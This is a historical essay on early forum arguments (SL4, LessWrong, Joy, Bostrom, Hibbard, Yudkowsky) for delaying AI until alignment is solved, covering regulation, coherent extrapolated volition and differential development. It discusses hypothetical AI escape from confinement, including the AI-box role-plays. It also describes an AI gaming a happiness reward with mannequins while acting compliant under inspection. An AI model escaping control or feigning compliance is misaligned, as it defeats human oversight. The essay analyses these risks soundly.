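# Early arguments for pausing AI because alignment is hard: SL4 in 2004 to LessWrong in 2011

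## SL4, the Singularity Institute and earlier calls to hold AI back

The early case for pausing artificial intelligence was made on two internet forums between 2004 and 2011, when no company had a system that alarmed the public. A few participants argued that people should put off building a superintelligent AI, a machine far better than any human at every kind of intellectual work, and raise human intelligence first. They thought such a machine would be safe only if its makers gave it the right goals, and that this was probably too hard for humans at their present level of ability. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash, argued this most fully. The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, disagreed and planned to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),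 which now calls for a halt itself.

### The terms of the discussion

Both sides took for granted an idea that the *Timeline of AI safety* credits to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than itself, which could then do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

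The forums discussed that proviso for years. Faults in an ordinary program show up in use, and somebody repairs them. A machine that has passed through an intelligence explosion may be able to stop its makers from repairing it, so they might get only one chance to set its goals correctly.

Participants used "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and "Unfriendly AI" for one whose goals are not. The terms do not describe an AI's manners or intentions. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) described the kind of case they had in mind, in which people tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody intends the harm, which happens because the machine is very good at reaching a goal that leaves out everything else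 people care about.

The last term is intelligence amplification, or IA, which means raising human intelligence. Methods could include drugs, genetics or a link between brain and computer. They could also include "uploading", in which a computer reproduces the processes of a particular brain closely enough to run that person's mind.

### An institute and two forums

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. They were trying to hasten the Singularity, the moment when intelligence greater than human appears and existing forecasts stop being useful, not to slow AI down. Early that year, Yudkowsky had sent three mailing lists a document called "The Plan to Singularity". The institute's official purpose, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research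 Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 it started work on Flare, a programming language for building that AI, and dropped it in 2003.

That purpose included the word "Friendly" from the start, and Yudkowsky published a long treatment, "Creating Friendly AI", in June 2001. He had therefore not been ignoring the danger before he concluded, at some point between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The reasoning was that intelligence determines how well a mind achieves its goals but does not force it to pursue human welfare. People care about one another because of a particular evolutionary and cultural history. A program has no such history, so it will not care about people unless somebody works out how to make it do so.

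If intelligence automatically produced good conduct, the fastest way to build superintelligence would also be the safest, and every year of delay would be wasted. But if good conduct has to be engineered, building superintelligence quickly without that engineering would be disastrous. Yudkowsky concluded that the institute had a harder job than he had thought, not that it should stop, and in April 2003 he was still looking for an executive director and bright programmers. The institute kept its founding purpose on its tax forms until 2006.

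He posted that appeal on SL4, a mailing list whose first message went out on 6 February 2000. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. Subscribers discussed superintelligent AI, transhumanism (the movement to use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits) and threats to human survival. Many already knew each other's opinions. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had argued by email over whether humans could understand posthuman minds at all, and Yudkowsky had joined the debate a week after his nineteenth birthday.

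LessWrong came later and reached many more people. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there about human reasoning and AI. His posts became the first material for LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009, where anyone could post and readers voted on posts. Wei Dai and Yudkowsky wrote on both SL4 and LessWrong, so much the same people could continue an argument across the two forums for years.

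### Four things that "pause" can mean

Much of the confusion in this debate, then and since, comes from using one word for four different acts.

A group can decline to build dangerous AI. It needs no one's permission and gives up only its own project, but other developers carry on. The group can also try to persuade them to stop. How much this achieves depends on who agrees, and in a field where the first success may decide the outcome for everyone, one capable team that continues can undo the effect of the others' restraint.

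Governments can make the work illegal, alone or by treaty. Unlike persuasion, a ban binds people who disagree with it. But it requires a definition of the forbidden work, a way of detecting it, and penalties that apply in every country where the work could move. Bill Hibbard's call for regulation on SL4 is closer to a ban than to persuasion, though regulation can stop well short of a ban.

The fourth act is to speed up some other technology, so that people have better defences or better judgement by the time the dangerous one arrives. Because this doesn't stop anyone's work, it can appeal to people who think bans are hopeless or who would never tell a scientist what to work on. It is a pause only in a relative sense, since the dangerous technology arrives after the other one but not necessarily at a later date than it otherwise would.

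Three writers had taken positions on these questions before Wei Dai did, and each had a different ground.

### A second road to superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between person and machine might grow so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly.

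Vinge argued that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. He accepted that it might be impossible, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But if it was possible, progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such an advance by law or custom would only ensure that someone else got it first. If he was right, bans would fail and persuasion would achieve little.

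Vinge also did not expect anyone to keep the machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would have thought of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, one day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner. Yudkowsky later tested the idea in two role-plays, in March and July 2002. He played a confined AI talking to a volunteer "gatekeeper" who was supposed to keep him in, and both volunteers released him. Two role-plays between humans are thin evidence about machines, but they do count against the confident claim that a sensible person would simply refuse.

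That left the question of which route to take, and Vinge introduced intelligence amplification as an alternative to AI. He used the term more narrowly than the forums later did. He mainly meant networks and interfaces, such as chess tournaments open to teams of one human and one computer, groupware that would let a committee think better than its members, and the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He saw direct connections to the brain as further off, but thought even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. He thought amplification would be much easier than AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Building on a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one.

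Unlike some in the later debate, Vinge did not argue that amplification should come first. He said he was not proposing that AI research be ignored or get less money. He had hoped amplification would prove clearly safer, but after reviewing his own proposals he could not say that it was. An early reader had told him that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. He also wrote that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and that a creature designed from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". He claimed only that amplification might give people more options. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he still listed amplification alongside AI and still asked how to make the bad versions of the Singularity less likely.

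Any plan to amplify people first depends on the amplified humans being more capable than the rest of us and at least as well-meaning. Vinge was unsure they would be as well-meaning, and that doubt is a serious objection to such a plan.

### Relinquishment

Bill Joy asked for something much stronger. He was chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was hardly hostile to computing. His article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, named three technologies that he thought could end the human species: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines.

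He argued that the products of these technologies can copy themselves, so one robot or engineered microbe can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and a large plant, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to be large undertakings. For the new technologies, knowledge alone would be enough, so the power to destroy on a vast scale would pass from states to small groups and individuals.

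Joy then considered proposed solutions. One was to settle space, but he objected that most of humanity would stay behind and the settlers would probably take the problem with them. Another was to build shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested an immune system for the whole biosphere, made of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could itself go wrong and attack the biosphere, just as a body's immune system can attack the body. He saw similar problems with shields against the other two technologies, which he thought were too powerful for anyone to build defences in time. The side effects of developing the defences, he wrote, would be "at least as dangerous as the technologies we are trying to protect against".

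The only option Joy had left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, on the reasoning that they took enormous effort to create and would then be easy for hostile states or terrorists to copy. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed, so in the terms set out above, one party declined to build before there was a legal ban. Joy also wanted scientists to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, which would add some pressure to persuasion.

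He acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Weapons programmes are military, and inspectors can more or less tell them from civilian work. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were commercial from the start, and verification gets harder the more closely forbidden work resembles legitimate work. He expected verification to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and he expected companies and citizens to resist the loss of secrecy and privacy. He called the problem difficult but not unsolvable. The article supports this only as a hope, because its precedent was a weapon that soldiers could do without and he had no example of people giving up something that businesses badly wanted to sell.

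The article caused a stir well beyond computing. *Manifest Technology* (Dixon, 2000), written for a New Jersey newspaper that October, called it a "controversial cover story". Joy debated before a large audience at Stanford University with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had prompted his worries, and Hans Moravec, the roboticist who expected machines to succeed humanity. Transhumanists were hostile. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published in May on the website of the Extropians, one of their main groups, accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking and described his idea of relinquishment as unrealistic. SL4 drew its readers from these circles, so anyone who proposed a halt there a few years later was addressing people who had already heard and ridiculed one such proposal, or who had friends who had.

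### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom was then a young philosopher at Oxford. He had discussed these matters with Joy, and he thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments on his draft. His 2002 paper made "existential risk" a standard term for a risk where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He put the chance of such a disaster at 25 per cent or more.

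The second half of the definition counts against permanent relinquishment. If humanity gave up advanced technology forever, it would survive but never reach its potential. Bostrom counts that as an existential disaster too, so by his definition only a temporary halt can succeed.

Like Vinge, he had a low opinion of bans, but he drew a distinction that Vinge had not. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can still work if some people break it, whereas a single breach of a ban on nanomachines that eat the biosphere would be fatal. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that has large commercial value and needs no rare materials.

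People can, however, influence how fast different technologies develop and in what order they arrive. Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. Vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanomachines before many powers have the machines. This is the fourth sense of "pause", although Bostrom did not rely on it alone. If dangerous nanotechnology were about to spread and some country refused controls, he was willing to accept other states using force.

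Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to accelerate rather than retard. He wrote that its dangers are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what", so postponing them gains nothing. He thought its benefits, however, would help with everything else. A superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanomachines and the first adequate defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

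He allowed one main exception. If it was important for the first superintelligence to come from an uploaded human mind rather than a programmed AI, then nanotechnology should come first, because it would make uploading much easier. He also recommended pursuing intelligence augmentation as vigorously as possible. Although the 2002 paper's general advice was to hurry, it already contained the elements of the later plan to enhance people first.

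### How long a delay is worth

The following year, Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* with the strongest case for haste he could make, estimating how many possible lives are lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star could power some 10⁴² computing operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ per second, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, 10³⁸ possible lives go unlived in every century before anyone settles those stars, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

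The estimate is smaller if it excludes simulated minds, but with ten billion biological humans per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though speed might seem to be all that matters. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A delay would therefore take away only a tiny part of the future, whereas an existential disaster would take away all of it. He wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

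He gave the result without the sum, but the sum is short. Let the future last *T* years if humanity reaches it, and let each year be equally valuable. Let *p* be the probability of reaching it. Now suppose that a delay of *d* years raises that probability by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *T*

which gives *d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01). A probability cannot exceed 1, so *d* is at least one hundredth of *T*. Take *T* to be one billion years and the answer is 10 million. It comes out higher if the future is longer than that, or if survival is less than certain. With *p* at 49 per cent, for example, the break-even delay is 20 million years.

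The huge numbers of lives cancel out because they multiply both sides equally, so the comparison depends only on how long the future is and how likely humanity is to reach it. On these premises the loss from waiting hardly matters, since even with more ordinary figures, a delay of a hundred years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in ten million.

The premises are open to dispute, and Bostrom disputed one of them himself. The sum treats a life that begins later as a full replacement for one that ends now. Many people hold that we should care about people who exist or will exist in any case, not people who merely might. On that view, extinction is terrible because it would take perhaps forty years, on average, from each of six billion people. Delay is also terrible, because if advanced technology might cure ageing and let people now alive enjoy the long future, those who die waiting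 lose nearly all the life they could have had. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a general catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. The sum also assumes that a civilisation which starts late is worth as much as one which starts early, which is fairly safe for a delay of fifty years but doubtful for one of ten million.

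The calculation shows how much a reduction in risk is worth, but it also supports waiting only if waiting would reduce the risk. The 2003 paper makes no argument about whether that is true of AI. It mentions the Singularity only as something that might let people now living survive long enough to see space colonized.

### How far the danger lay in the goals

All three writers knew that a superintelligence might have the wrong goals, and each came close to the problem. Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. He rejected the idea because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and competition would then favour the more dangerous model. He did not say that the rules would be impossible to write.

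Joy came closest when he wrote that a career spent trying to make software reliable had taught him that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He could have built an argument on that, but he moved on to self-replication and small groups with terrible weapons. When he discussed intelligent robots at length, he borrowed from Moravec the fear that a superior competitor would outbid humans for matter, energy and space, which could happen even if every robot served its owner faithfully.

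Bostrom described the error through the story of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in a list of possible causes of sudden extinction, ordered by likelihood, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. He wrote that people "might make a mistake" with the goals, but he did not ask how hard the mistake would be to avoid, or whether the people trying to avoid it were clever enough.

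Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on whether waiting would reduce the danger. If the danger is the same whenever people face it, they may as well face it soon and collect the benefits. But if it comes from a technical problem that is very hard now, and that more capable people with more time would be more likely to solve, waiting lowers the risk. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even a slight reduction would justify a very long wait.

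## The dispute on SL4 in 2003 and 2004: regulation, difficulty and a different use of effort

A delay needs someone who can impose it, most obviously a government. SL4 subscribers spent much of May 2003 arguing over whether governments should have any say in how people build AI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, started the argument on 9 May when he posted his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to SL4 and another AI mailing list. The guidelines were design recommendations from the Singularity Institute (SIAI), based on *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

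That work also contained the institute's position on regulation, which Hibbard quoted. Yudkowsky expected that any attempt to get Congress to enforce a set of rules would produce "completely unworkable" ones. He also thought rules were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to cope with the problems of Friendly AI.

### Hibbard's three options

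Hibbard thought this wrongly assumed that researchers would make the decision. They would have the ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, not five thousand. The corporation or government that owned the computer would decide what the AI was for, and he expected corporations to choose profit and governments to choose political and military power. Well-meaning researchers could not prevent this, because a rich organisation could hire them, buy their results or read what they published. A government could also seize their work and forbid them to publish it, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, backed by a political movement strong enough to make the owners comply.

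The discussion split into many threads, and on 26 May Hibbard answered them together in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). He listed three policies. A country could prohibit AI, as Joy had proposed under the name "relinquishment". It could allow AI without regulation, which he thought the institute and most people on the list favored. Or it could allow AI and regulate it, which he preferred.

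He rejected prohibition for a political and a technical reason. He argued that voters would never agree on when to stop, because AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of work. And as the technology matured, the only way to prevent outlaws from building AIs would be to halt technological progress worldwide, which he said "won't happen".

He thought the second option was just as unrealistic. Science fiction had prepared the public to fear intelligent machines, and once real ones began to surprise people, politicians would regulate them just as they regulate nuclear power. If politicians somehow left them unregulated, he put the probability of an unsafe AI close to 1, since even decent institutions might compromise on safety for mildly selfish reasons.

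But Hibbard did not want regulation to begin at once. He believed real machine intelligence was decades away because no research at the time was making progress on what he called the grounding problem. In his view, a program cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought rules would be "counter-productive" until some project made a breakthrough. He also expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give governments time to act. He wanted research to go ahead freely and the state to step in when it began to succeed, so his proposal was not a pause in any of the four senses.

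Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, had pointed out on 23 May that timing mattered a great deal. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually and society can respond, from a hard takeoff, in which one system improves itself so fast that nobody outside the project can intervene. In a hard takeoff, waiting for visible success before regulating would fail, because success and loss of control would arrive almost together. Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if things happened that quickly.

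His case against prohibition is also hard to reconcile with his case for regulation. He considered the objection that rules would slow down law-abiding projects and let an outlaw win. He replied that having to hide their large computers, network connections and clever designers would slow outlaws down more. But outlaws would have to hide the same things under a total ban. If hiding them is such a handicap, prohibition is more practical than he allowed.

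The two can be reconciled. Under regulation, the lawful projects keep working, and Hibbard imagined the United States paying for a safe AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He compared the sums available: a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion and a defence budget of $0.4 trillion. The state would need to hold outlaws back only until its own project finished. A ban has no such end point, so enforcement has to succeed for as long as the ban lasts. This is a difficulty for any indefinite halt, but much less of one for a halt that ends when people have solved a particular problem.

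He called countries that would not regulate AI "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would become more numerous, cooperate better and build AI first because they were richer.

### Why Yudkowsky thought no rule would work

Yudkowsky had already answered the first critique within a day. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), he argued that Hibbard had misidentified the danger. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and "the problem is people doing it by accident". He wrote that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". A company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to its own profits would lose control of the machine like anyone else, rather than rule the world, because the machine would not do what its makers thought they had told it to do.

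He listed six assumptions that he believed lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. They included the claims that AIs are tools that amplify their users' aims, that everyone's AI will improve at roughly the same rate so that no "first" AI matters, that anyone can give an AI any morality they like, and that a government employee can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe. He conceded that if these assumptions were true, the question might be ordinary politics.

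The disagreement is about whether the builders would lack good motives or lack knowledge. Laws can influence motives. A factory owner knows how not to poison a river, and a fine gives them a reason not to. But if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, a law requiring safety won't give them that knowledge. Yudkowsky said he could not write guidelines that would protect a project unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He could imagine that simple rules might exist that worked without this understanding, perhaps handed down from after the Singularity, but he could not yet write them. He saw no chance at all of forcing Friendly AI on a developer who opposed it.

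This is a strong argument against rules about *how* to build a superintelligence, but a much weaker one against a rule that nobody may build one. An inspector needs a theory of Friendly AI to certify a design as safe, but can notice without one that a company is working on a forbidden project, provided the law can define the project. Yudkowsky wrote that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough computing power people might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it, whereas "Friendliness, of course, cannot be brute-forced". He did not suggest limiting the size of computers, although officials could have measured it, and a limit would have directly targeted that danger without requiring any judgement about an AI's morality.

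The same remark undermines his 2001 position, which relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. If brute force can substitute for understanding, the leading project may be the one with the most hardware.

At the institute's request, Hibbard drafted a regulation that a government could enforce. His own design for a safe AI used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it a reward. The reward would be human happiness, and experts in human behaviour would train the AI to recognise it in people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard thought regulators would not have to follow a superintelligence's detailed thoughts, because its values would determine whether it was safe, and regulators could check those values.

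Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that vast numbers of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy this reward as well as happy people would. While the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight, pleasing people would be the best way for it to earn the reward. An inspector watching it during that period would see the behaviour the regulation required.

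Hibbard (2003) replied in the same thread the next day, starting from the claim that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects. Two years later he returned to the point, complaining that Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence worse than an ordinary human at telling people from dolls. But Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the AI confusing them. An AI that had learned to value smiles might manufacture mannequins even if it knew they felt nothing. More intelligence would make it better at obtaining smiles but would give it no reason to start caring about the people behind them. Hibbard himself had written on 26 May that "values and intelligence are independent", which is hard to reconcile with his reply.

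Yudkowsky's case against legislators followed from this. In a message of 29 May, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not grasp "how little it knows". He was objecting to more than a lack of technical training, which advisers could supply. A legislature might adopt a plausible rule such as Hibbard's, see that early systems obeyed it, and become confident at the wrong moment. He added that democratic authority gives people an illusion of infallibility and leaves them with too little humility to survive the Singularity.

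Hibbard answered the charge of incompetence by pointing out that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. Officials would not have to work out each design for themselves, because the designers would have to satisfy them, as with any dangerous technology. He also took offence on the public's behalf. In a note added to his critique, he compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who claimed to serve humanity but had contempt for ordinary humans. His objection was about who has the right to take such a risk for everybody, and Yudkowsky's reply did not settle that question because it addressed only who is competent to judge the risk. A small group might understand the danger better than Congress and still have no authority to risk other people's lives.

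Together, Hibbard's rule and Yudkowsky's view of the problem imply a halt. Hibbard wanted designers to convince a competent regulator that their systems were safe. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe, and he admitted to Hibbard that his own theory was incomplete. A regulator who understood this would have to refuse every application, including the institute's, until somebody solved the problem. Neither man drew this conclusion. Hibbard believed a safe design was within reach, and Yudkowsky believed the regulator would not know enough to refuse.

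### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had also told Hibbard that choosing values fairly was the easy part. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would know how to give it values that represented humanity, and could avoid fixing one civilisation's morality in place for the next billion years. People of the present, he said, are almost certainly barbarians by some future standard. In May 2004 he published his proposal for what the AI should do instead, which he first called collective volition and later coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

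The starting point is the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would extend this correction to everything people care about. In this extrapolation, it would model human minds and predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be and had grown up further together with other people. Unlike a vote or an opinion poll, the extrapolation counts people who would change their minds on learning the facts as if they had already done so.

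Some of these predictions would be better founded than others, and Yudkowsky described three ways they could vary. *Spread* is unpredictability that arises when small differences in how the person learned and reflected would lead to different wishes. *Muddle* is contradiction that remains among a person's wishes after the correction. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred's case has hardly any distance, because he would agree to box B as soon as somebody told him about the diamond. A conclusion he would reach only after centuries of learning might make no sense to him today.

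The AI would then look for coherence, which requires strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Coherence rises as more people want something and want it more intensely, and falls as more people object. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for objectors to destroy coherence than for supporters to create it. The AI could act if almost everyone, after reflection, would want an end to some disease, but not if half of humanity would still want the whole world to follow one religion and the other half would be appalled.

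The AI would carry out people's wishes where they cohered and otherwise refrain from choosing for them. Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic" because humanity's extrapolated wish might be for a different procedure, which the AI would then adopt instead. He also allowed that the calculation might not produce a reliable answer. In that case, the system doing the calculation, which was supposed to be powerful but non-sentient, would not create a superintelligent mind.

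The scheme is appealing because the programmers only need to specify a way of finding out what is good, without knowing the answer themselves. The procedure would give the same answer whoever ran it, so rival groups would have less reason to fight over control.

But specifying the procedure was a very large task, and Yudkowsky left most of it undone. He had told Hibbard in 2003 that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. The phrase "the person they wished to be" is nowhere near that standard. Even the order in which to apply the corrections is unclear, and someone who first learns more and then becomes kinder might end up with different wishes from someone who becomes kinder first.

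The goal would also have to stay the same while the AI rewrote its own program. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, noted that the institute planned to prove mathematically that the system's main goal would never change, but had published no details. He added that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle, since any consistent formal system of the relevant kind contains true statements that it cannot prove. The missing details were the more serious problem, because the theorem does not show that this claim about the AI's goal is one of those unprovable statements.

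Hibbard also questioned whether humanity's wishes would cohere at all. He pointed out that predicting the future yields a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no single volition that holds across them. In that case, Yudkowsky's scheme would have the AI do nothing, but Hibbard asked how that would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. Humanity would be in the same position as before, except that the institute would have shown others how much progress was possible.

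Errors would also be hard to detect. If the AI announced a plan that horrified everyone, it might have gone wrong, or it might have correctly found something that people would endorse if they were wiser. The further those wiser judgments were from people's current ones, the harder it would be to tell the two cases apart by inspecting the plan, so confidence would have to come from understanding the design. A human check on the final result would help only where the checkers could judge it. Yudkowsky was aware of the danger and discussed what would happen if the process worked "as designed, but not as planned" and harmed people.

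Hibbard's political objections had not changed. He found it hard to imagine the institute building true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the American government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a computer science professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work. By 2005 Hibbard had also considered what would happen if the institute went into politics to prevent others from creating AI. He predicted that it would very probably lose, because voters would be getting such large benefits from increasingly intelligent information systems.

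### Wei Dai's suggestion

Wei Dai had taken part in SL4 since 2002, when he started a thread on "supergoal stability". A supergoal is an AI's highest goal, from which its other goals derive. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025), he said his argument against the institute's plan began in 2004 and quoted what he had written then. He had suggested that the institute could perhaps "do more good by putting more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". He had also suggested that it could explore other approaches to the Singularity, such as studying human cognition and planning for intelligence amplification once the necessary technologies existed.

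He did not name the thread when he quoted himself. The most likely source is "SIAI's direction", which he opened on 23 October 2004, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. But the timeline mostly lists messages that began a thread, so the words could come from a reply in another thread.

If the October date is right, Wei Dai made the suggestion while subscribers were already discussing what the institute should do with its money and its only well-known researcher. The day before, in a thread about a donation appeal, Jeff Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, had explained how Yudkowsky might publish in academic journals or get a research post without a doctorate. Medina wanted the institute to do its existing work better, while Wei Dai was asking whether that work was the best thing for it to do.

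The institute already knew about the other routes. In the May issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Tyler Emerson (2004) mentioned brain interfaces and biological augmentation as ways of reaching the Singularity. Wei Dai's contribution was to suggest that the institute spend effort on them.

This passage does not yet make the later argument for a pause. He addressed one small non-profit. He did not ask governments to ban anything or AI researchers to stop, and he did not say outright that the institute should give up building Friendly AI. "More resources" could mean a modest change in the institute's budget. In the quoted sentence he also did not claim that the problem was too hard for humans, a claim that became central to his fuller argument in 2011. Hibbard, who wanted an agency with powers over every large AI project, had asked for far more control over other people's work.

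Still, two of the four meanings of "pause" appear here in outline. An institute that moved its effort from building to warning would be partly declining to build, and planning for amplification is only a first step towards changing the order in which technologies arrive. He acknowledged that the technologies for amplification were not yet available, so studying cognition and making plans in 2004 would not by itself have made anyone more intelligent or delayed AI.

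Publicity is harder to classify, because a warning might persuade researchers to hold back or convince ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and worth pursuing. When Wei Dai reopened the dispute in 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes commented that trying to build a Friendly AI and loudly drawing attention to the risk were separate decisions. He thought there was a reasonable initial case that the publicity had brought AI closer, though it had also helped create a field of safety research, and he pointed out that Wei Dai had himself recommended publicity in 2004. This is a fair criticism of the 2004 proposal as a means of delay, since its effect would have depended on who heard the warning and what they did next.

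A small organisation had good reasons to follow this advice. Warnings are useful even if the people giving them cannot solve the problem, while a partial solution to Friendly AI may be worth nothing when somebody switches on a superintelligence. The less likely the institute was to succeed at building Friendly AI, the more reason it had to spend any further money on something else. The strength of the advice therefore depended on how hard Friendly AI was, and on whether anybody could know that.

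### Harder than the thing it had to beat

On 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky gave his view of both questions in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He was replying to Justin Corwin's essay on how to present the economic value of AI to investors, not to Wei Dai. In stating the institute's strategy, he wrote that humane life would survive only if someone built a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. He called building a Friendly AI difficult and building the self-improving thing "not an easy problem, but easier".

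He explained that building a Friendly AI imposed restrictions that a careless developer could ignore. He had once thought he could try promising algorithms and see what worked. Instead, he would have to use only algorithms whose success he understood, fit them all into one complete theory, and avoid letting the AI change itself in ways that were merely likely to be safe.

Those premises make a poor case for racing. If two equally able teams start together and one has the harder task, the other will probably finish first. The careful team needs a head start, much better people, or a way to slow its rivals. Yudkowsky was counting on better understanding. He had written off regulation and saw little hope of winning over developers who were only casually interested in safety, which left the option of slowing rivals almost unexplored. Yet his own account of the difficulty made delay valuable,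 because each year in which nobody else approached a self-improving AI would give the institute another year to work on its theory.

Such a delay would have to be selective, though. If it stopped Friendly AI research too, the careful team would be just as far behind when work resumed. In any pause meant to let people solve the problem, somebody has to keep working on safety, or on making people better able to do that work, while the rest wait.

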